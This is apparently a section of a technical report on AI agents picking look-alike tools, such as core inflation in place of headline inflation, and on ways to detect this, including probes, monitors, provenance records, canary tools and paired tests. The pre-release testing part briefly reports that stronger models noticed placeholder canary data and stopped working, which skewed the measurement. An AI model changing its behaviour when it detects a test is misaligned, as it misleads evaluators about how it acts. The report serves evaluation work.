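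### Silent amplification in scientific tools

Errors can also grow as they spread. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) use "silent amplification" for cases where a minor tool limitation becomes a serious error because the agent treats a partial result as complete evidence. They audited 15 biological databases and other resources available through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific tools. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

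A manual review of 198 test cases confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API, the interface through which other programs use a database, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that turns the API into a tool for the agent. The other 14 arose in the resource itself or in the agent's interpretation, or had no clear origin.

In one example, an agent searched the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, which has more than 61,000 entries but returns at most 1,000 per search. The agent presented the capped results as complete, when disclosing the cap would have made it harmless. An agent that counted the results of a broad search could then report 1,000 structures when there were many more.

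The other example is closer to the inflation case, where the word "core" was lost. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, files the protein phospho-SMAD3 under plain SMAD3. The prefix means that the protein carries a phosphate group, which can change what it does in the cell. Without the prefix, an agent can present data on one form of the protein as evidence about the other.

The audit examined incomplete or altered results from tools, not agents choosing the wrong tool. It is evidence of how errors spread, but not of how often wrong substitutions occur. The figure of 91 out of 198 isn't a usable rate for silent failures in general either, because the researchers designed the test cases around suspected problems.

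### From a wrong step to a wrong conclusion

No published study seems to trace a choice between two similar tools to a wrong scientific or business conclusion. Several studies of scientific work come close, but in them the agent chose the wrong method, setting or source rather than the wrong tool.

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an astrophysics research system. Without the documentation for a standard cosmology program, the system often called plausible but incorrect functions. In about 47% of these trials, it set the main parameters correctly but still produced wrong numbers, with no error message. It did far better with the documentation, but in most trials of one task it left out a single setting, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

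On longer research tasks, the system presented such results as findings. Rawat and Flek asked it to estimate the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, from supernova data that cannot determine the constant. The system's estimate reflected only the range it had assumed at the start, but it reported the number as a measurement. Its estimates of one galaxy's mass differed between trials by a factor of nearly 1,000, and it did not warn in any trial that its estimate was unreliable.

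Other studies find similar mistakes early in an analysis. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) classifies each wrong answer by its first error. In biology, these errors were concentrated in the choice or use of a method (29.8%), often because a model used a generic statistical procedure instead of one specific to the field. As with the inflation tools, a generic procedure would still return a believable number.

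Agents that summarise medical research offer a closer parallel. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) includes a review of 20 logs from such agents. In 6 of them, the agent chose its sources badly, for example by using studies that may have been sound but did not match the patients or treatments in the question. Such errors often carried through to the conclusion. But 18 of the 20 logs contained errors in how the agent combined its evidence, so choosing better sources would not have been enough to correct most of the summaries.

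### The chance of a clean run

A simple formula shows how small error rates add up over a long task. Let $p$ be the chance that a call is a wrong substitution, and $d$ the share of wrong substitutions that the agent or a check catches in time. A single call then leaves an uncaught substitution with probability $p(1 - d)$. If the calls are independent, the chance that a run of $n$ calls contains none is

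$P(\text{clean}) = \big(1 - p(1 - d)\big)^n$

With $p = 0.03$, $d = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, this gives $0.985^{20} \approx 0.74$, so about one run in four would contain at least one uncaught substitution. The table keeps $p$ at 0.03 and varies $d$ and $n$.

| Calls | None caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

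These inputs are illustrative. In the canary experiment, commercial models chose the most relevant kinds of look-alike in about 1% to 3% of the tasks that offered them, so 0.03 is a fairly pessimistic value for $p$. Because $p$ applies only to calls where a look-alike is visible, $n$ should count only those calls. A run with 50 calls might have five such calls.

Kraishan's results give a rough idea of $d$. If agents raise false alarms equally often whether or not the value is wrong, detection rates of 58.8% with a fault and 26.8% without one imply that they actually noticed about 44% of the wrong values. Agents that treated the result as a problem still recovered no more often overall than those that didn't (55.6% against 55.7%), though they did somewhat better when Kraishan compared runs with the same type of fault.

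A run with an uncaught substitution can still reach the right conclusion, as in the savings example. If a quarter of uncaught substitutions changed the conclusion, the chance that none did so in a 20-call run would be about 0.93 instead of 0.74.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, and mistakes can be either more or less clustered than it implies. An agent that confuses core with headline inflation for October will probably do so for September too, so mistakes cluster in the same runs. In the extreme case, where all 20 calls in a run are right or wrong together and a check catches all the mistakes or none, 98.5% of runs would be clean and the other 1.5% would each contain 20 wrong results.

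One mistake can make the next more likely. In Babu and Indukuri's runs without planted errors and with at least three scored actions, agents used the wrong record for 3% of actions in the first two steps and 28% in the third. The increase is partly due to the test's design, which added similar names or removed identifying details as the task went on. But people also replace names with "it" or "that account" in real conversations, so some increase seems likely in practice.

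The share of errors caught can also change during a run. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents act correctly straight after a mistake in scientific tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. The study covers mistakes in general, many of which produced error messages. An agent is probably most likely to catch a wrong substitution right after the call, while the tool's name is still in the context. Once a summary has turned "core inflation" into "inflation", the agent would have to go back to the original call or look the figure up again to catch the error.

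## Detecting a wrong substitution before and after the call

A developer can look for a wrong substitution before the agent makes the call, when the result arrives, across the whole run, or in tests before release. Signals inside the model catch some of the calls it was unsure about but miss confident mistakes. Most automatic checks on results look for corrupted data, so they miss the core inflation figure, which isn't corrupted. The checks that catch this error compare what the tool measures with what the user needs. Wrong substitutions seem to be rare, so even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms unless it looked only at calls where a mix-up is likely.

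### Hesitation before the call

A language model writes a tool's name one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole name is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model's margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most probable names, and a program can hold back any call with a small margin.

Three invented cases show what the program would catch by holding back calls with a margin below 0.2. The tool `headline_inflation` is on another server and returns the same rate as `get_cpi_change_12m`.

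| Case | `get_cpi_change_12m` | `get_core_cpi_change_12m` | `headline_inflation` | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and wrong | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Caught |
| Confident and wrong | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.93 | Missed |
| Torn between two right tools | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | False alarm |

The program can avoid the false alarm by adding together the probabilities of equivalent tools, but someone has to identify those tools first. There is no similar fix for the confident mistake, because a model trained on many texts saying that economists prefer core inflation may give the core tool a high probability even when it is the wrong tool.

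*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such signals on 469 to 496 BFCL calls per model. It scores each signal by AUROC, the chance that the signal rates a randomly chosen wrong call as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Signal | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
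|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between the first pieces of the names | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the name the model wrote | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Margin between full names | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The first-piece margin did badly largely because the model's output rarely began with a tool name. Even when it did, the margin couldn't separate `get_core_cpi_change_12m` from `get_cpi_change_12m`, since both start with `get`. The full-name margin did much better, but it requires scoring every candidate name, which took more than twice as long as reading the prompt. The models were also small and old, and each made only 10 to 19 errors. A call counted as an error if its tool name didn't match an answer key, so some of those calls might still have returned what the user needed.

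Another approach is to ask the model for the same call several times and measure how much the answers differ. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested this on eight models of up to 12 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per request. On the 200 BFCL requests that offer several functions, disagreement scored an average AUROC of 0.73. The summed log-probabilities of a single answer scored 0.76 with about a tenth of the computation. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to draw ten samples instead of one.

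Ye and colleagues explain that models assign high probability to most tokens in a function call. The average was 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered general-knowledge questions. Repeated samples therefore tend to be identical. In the confident case above, the model gives the core tool a probability of 0.96, so there is about a two-in-three chance that all ten samples name it.

Holding back uncertain calls also blocks correct ones. On the requests that needed several calls and came with unneeded functions, refusing the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy from 79% on all requests to 86% on the rest. This refused about 11 wrong answers and 19 correct ones for every 100 requests. The errors include wrong arguments as well as wrong tools, and Ye and colleagues don't report a separate score for look-alike tools.

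### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on the activations from calls already labelled right or wrong. In its simplest form, it computes

$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$

where $z$ is the list of activations at the end of the written call, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The program can read the probe after the model has written the call but before running it.

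Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect errors in BFCL calls by openly available models. Most probes scored an AUROC above 0.80, and those on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion. But at thresholds that caught 90% of the errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct calls by the larger models and 50–60% of those by the smaller ones.

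Yeats and colleagues provide very little evidence about wrong substitutions. They sort errors into six types, such as invented tools and wrong argument values, but none of the six is choosing an existing but unsuitable tool. Of the 750 requests, 550 offered only one tool. Probes for wrong argument values also transferred poorly between datasets. They scored 0.92 or more when trained and tested on the same dataset, but at best 0.70–0.75 on a different one. A developer would probably need labelled mistakes from their own catalog to train a probe.

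The detailed results in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) show that its classifier caught only 53% of the bad calls by GPT-OSS-20B. The paper reports that the classifier found 86% of them, against 79% for a method that compares three repeated answers, but the 86% is an average over good and bad calls. The comparison method therefore did better on this model. It also raised no false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the weak results of Ye and colleagues. However, most of the tasks were simple calculations by specialised agents, where correct answers may hardly vary. Here too, the labels combine wrong tools with wrong arguments.

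A related method could help when the right tool is missing. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, predicted whether a model was about to call a tool when none of those offered applied. Their AUROC was at least 0.91 on all six models, which had up to 14 billion parameters. Using the prediction to decide when to adjust the model's activations reduced such calls from 13.1% to 2.6%. They did not test choices between the right tool and a look-alike.

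Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over a few example requests for each tool to get a "tool vector". They treated a call as risky when the new request was about equally close to two of these vectors. This method scored 0.74 to 0.79 on BFCL, but the score is misleading because nearly all the errors were in tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Checking only whether a list had at least two such tools, without using the activations, scored 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the vectors scored only 0.51 to 0.63.

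Wu and colleagues also used the vectors to pick the right tool from ten similar candidates in the MetaTool benchmark. This worked for 43% to 77% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 75% for an ordinary text embedding of the request. So for similar tools, the activations seemed to contain little useful information beyond the wording of the request. All these activation methods also need access to a model's internals, which most developers who use commercial models don't have.

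### Will the agent notice a wrong result?

After the call, the agent itself might doubt the result. In early work on this, *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues gave five models a broken calculator for 300 arithmetic problems. The calculator returned answers with a changed digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign, and showed no error message. GPT-3.5 answered 23% of the problems correctly, and 53% when warned that the tool could be wrong. The same warning raised GPT-4's score from 76% to 82%.

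Models found errors more easily in problems they could solve on their own. They were also better at spotting a wrong number when its digits looked different from those of the right one, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less. Neither clue helps much with last month's inflation rate, which the model can't work out on its own. The warning wouldn't quite fit either, because the core tool is working correctly.

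Later work studied longer tasks and more believable errors. Kraishan reviews several examples, including PALADIN, which trained agents on failed calls and raised their recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. But PALADIN dealt with execution errors. In ToolMaze, a benchmark that compares visible and silent failures, recovery dropped most when the failure was silent.

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs of real e-commerce workflows at 167 points and gave the agent the correct value, a believable wrong one or an error message. The wrong values included a neighbouring product category and a similar but incorrect item, which is roughly what a look-alike tool might return. Across ten recent models, wrong values cut task success to about half of what it was with correct values, while error messages did less harm.

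Agents often failed to notice the wrong value. Some that noticed did not fetch it again, and some that fetched it again still didn't use the correct one. Zhang and colleagues added a "State Checker" that made agents notice and refetch more often, but it improved final success only a little. A wrong substitution would be even harder to repair, because the core inflation tool would return 3.6% every time, whereas in RITE fetching the value again from the same source gets the correct one.

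Asking the agent how confident it is is also a doubtful check. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that return evidence, such as search, made agents systematically overconfident.

### Rules about what a tool normally returns

A program can check results without relying on the agent's judgment. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) learns rules from normal runs, for instance that a price is always positive or that one date never comes before another. If a result breaks a rule, the program passes the result on with a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try.

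The rules caught 79.6% of silent faults from ToolMaze and wrongly flagged 1.39% of sound results. Someone who hadn't seen the types of rule also modelled faults on real incidents, and the rules caught about 46% of those. When the fault was hidden in believable text, they caught 6 of 27.

The core inflation figure would break none of these rules, because they describe how the core tool normally behaves. The study's faults were all corrupted results, so it doesn't show that the method can catch a wrong tool. With four DeepSeek and Qwen models, the notes raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%, but in a separate test the gain disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of other tools. An alarm about the core tool should therefore probably report a possible mistake and also name `get_cpi_change_12m`.

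### Does the result answer the question?

To catch the core inflation figure, a check has to compare it with what the user needs. The program can have a model write down those needs before it sees any tools. Here, the user needs a percentage for all consumers in the country, over the 12 months to October 2026, covering everything they buy. If the model writes this description after choosing the core tool, it may describe that tool instead of the user's needs.

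The table shows four kinds of check applied to the agent's mistake. The checks in the first four rows compare the result with the list. In the fifth row, a second model sees the call, the tool's description and the result, but not the user's question. It writes the question that the result answers, and the program compares that question with the user's. The checks in the remaining rows use another tool or a changed request.

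| Check | Does it catch core inflation used as headline inflation? |
|---|---|
| Unit | No, both rates are percentages |
| Population | No, both cover all consumers |
| Date | No, both cover the same 12 months |
| Definition | Yes, if the check can see what the core tool leaves out |
| Second model states the question | Yes, if it sees an accurate description |
| Calculate the rate from `get_cpi_index` | Yes, the index gives 4.4% |
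| Call another server's core inflation tool | No, it also returns 3.6% |
| Ask for a different month | No, the core rate changes too |
| Ask the same question in other words | Only if the agent now picks another tool |
| Ask for core inflation by name | Yes, if the agent makes the same call for both questions |

The unit, population and date checks are still useful because they would catch an agent that treated the index as a percentage, used a price index for pensioners or used last year's rate. The definition check needs more than the number 3.6, so the program has to supply the tool's description or contract as well. If the description is as vague as "Returns annual inflation", the check has no definition to compare.

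The second model has the same limitation. Given the original description, it would write a question such as "How much did core consumer prices rise over the 12 months to October 2026?" The program then has to detect that "core" matters for a question about wages. If the second model is given only the agent's summary, "inflation was 3.6%", it will write a question about inflation and the mistake will go undetected.

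Comparing two tools' results can reveal an error only if the tools can fail differently. They may not if their servers copied the same code or draw on the same series under different names. When the results do differ, the difference doesn't show which tool answers the question. The program comparing them also needs a tolerance that ignores rounding but not a gap of 0.8 points.

Tests that change the request are most useful when the change should lead the agent to a different tool. Questions about core and headline inflation need different calls, so an agent that makes the same call for both has got at least one wrong. Changing the month in a question tests only whether the tool responds to its input.

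The verdicts in the table come from reasoning about one example. None of the experiments described so far measured how often these four kinds of check catch wrong substitutions.

### Records of where each number came from

The definition check becomes impossible once a summary has shortened "core inflation" to "inflation". A program can prevent this by keeping a provenance record beside each value, showing where it came from:

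```
value:      3.6 percent
tool:       get_core_cpi_change_12m
arguments:  month = 2026-10
measures:   change in consumer prices over 12 months,
            all items except food and energy
```

The program should write the record, because a model might leave out the detail that matters. It should also link each calculated value to its inputs, so that the claim of a 0.5% rise in real pay can be traced back to the core tool. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping provenance so that one tool's limitations don't spread unnoticed. Detecting a wrong substitution still requires a later check, which can use this record.

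*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such records, with 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. An "Evidence Ledger" ties every fact to the call that produced it and to the thing it describes. If an agent reads that charge C1 was $49.99, this doesn't count as evidence for the amount of charge C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. By the same logic, a core inflation rate would not count as evidence of the headline rate, even in a month when the two were equal.

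A fixed program then replays each run and checks whether the agent had the required evidence before it acted. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, correctly judged 97.7% of proposed actions when it only had to allow, block or defer them. It met the full standard on 60.3% of tasks where it had to gather the evidence and take one action itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the figures were 96.5% and 52.7%. Agents often stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had the evidence, but once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

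These are failure rates for agents, so they don't show how well a ledger detects wrong substitutions in practice. Lin and colleagues wrote the evidence requirements for each case in advance. In ordinary use, a person or system would have to specify that the evidence for the wage question must cover all consumer prices, which is the same judgment the agent got wrong.

Looser rules for reviewing runs miss wrong substitutions. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from datasheets, rules about which tools an agent had used caught every planted failure. This was guaranteed because the researchers had planted the failures by withholding the tools that the rules checked for. An agent that used its tools on the wrong document would have passed. Likewise, a rule that requires a call to any inflation tool would pass an agent that called the core inflation tool by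 mistake.

Soni's benchmark *ToolFailBench* (2026) examines more closely how models use tool results. It has 750 tasks in which the tool's result contradicts something a model might believe, and 250 that need no tool. A rule-based program and two language models label each run for skipped tools, ignored results, invented results and unnecessary calls. The best of 19 models used tools properly in 86.33% of runs. Models ignored results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.24%, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity.

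An agent that calls the core tool and faithfully reports 3.6% makes none of these four errors. ToolFailBench rewards agents for trusting the tool over their own expectations, while Tools Fail rewards the opposite. Both tests are reasonable, but agents could score better on ToolFailBench by questioning results less.

Reviewers also have to separate the wrong choice from its consequences. *ToolMATH* found that wrong tool choices occurred alongside a wider range of other errors when distractors were present, so the first visible mistake in a log may not be the one that caused the failure.

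### Tests before release

Developers can plant canary tools that look like their own important tools and count the calls to them, as Anand and Chattaraj did. Detection is easy because a canary's name in the log is proof that the agent called it. The canaries need to return realistic results. In early runs with obvious placeholder data, the stronger models noticed and stopped working, which made them seem less likely to call canaries.

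Canaries measure how often an agent picks a look-alike. To measure how often a check catches the mistake, a developer can run paired tests with the tools swapped:

1. Record a run in which the agent correctly calls `get_cpi_change_12m` and gets 4.4%.
2. Make a copy, and replace that call and its result with a call to `get_core_cpi_change_12m` and 3.6%.
3. Continue both runs from that point, and record the alarms and the final answers.

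An alarm in the altered run counts as a detection and an alarm in the original run counts as a false alarm, so nobody has to decide afterwards which call was wrong. RITE uses nearly the same design, but it inserts corrupted values instead of results from a different tool.

This wouldn't work for the signals used before a call, because the model never chose the core tool in the altered run, and its probabilities and activations would reveal the swap. Those signals have to be tested on mistakes the model made itself, for example in canary runs, and most of them haven't been. The published scores for repeated samples and probes cover a mix of errors, and even the tool-name errors in Wu and colleagues' study may include calls that would have been harmless.

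The test also needs many pairs of original and swapped calls, because even 100 pairs leave a check's error rates uncertain. If a check catches 90 of 100 swaps and wrongly flags 5 of the 100 originals, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, and its false alarm rate between 2% and 11%. Over 9,900 correct calls, that false alarm rate would produce between about 200 and 1,100 false alarms.

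### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 100 are wrong substitutions. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound calls. It raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so of 585 alarms, only 15% are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are wrong substitutions, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \dfrac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1 - \pi) f}$

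The published detectors would do worse. A probe with the rates that Yeats and colleagues found for the larger models would raise 3,366 false alarms to catch the same 90 substitutions, or about 37 for each substitution caught. The rules in Outcome Monitors would raise only about 138 false alarms but might catch none of the substitutions.

The developer can raise the share of flags that are correct by checking only calls to tools with a known look-alike in the visible set. The table assumes that 1,000 of the 10,000 calls are of this kind, and that the detector still catches 90% of wrong substitutions and flags 5% of correct calls.

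| Calls checked | Substitutions among them | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Substitutions missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 1,000, complete list of look-alikes | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| 1,000, list misses some pairs | 80 | 72 | 46 | 61% | 28 |
| 1,000, list misses most pairs | 40 | 36 | 48 | 43% | 64 |

A complete list of easily confused tools removes 450 false alarms without hiding any wrong substitutions. An incomplete list also reduces false alarms, but it hides the substitutions nobody thought of. Developers should therefore build the list from embeddings, canary runs and past mistakes as well as from shared wording.

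The detector may also do worse on the calls that remain. Among correct calls, a model is most likely to be uncertain about those that choose between similar tools, so more than 5% of these could trigger a false alarm. Something similar happened with Wu and colleagues' tool vectors, which lost most of their apparent predictive power within the lists that contained the errors.

For a known pair of tools that only look things up, the agent could skip the detector and call both. That would take 1,000 extra calls in this example. The agent would then get both rates, 3.6% and 4.4%, each with its definition. If the two rates lead to different answers, as they do for the wage question, the agent would have to work out which one the user needs, or ask.
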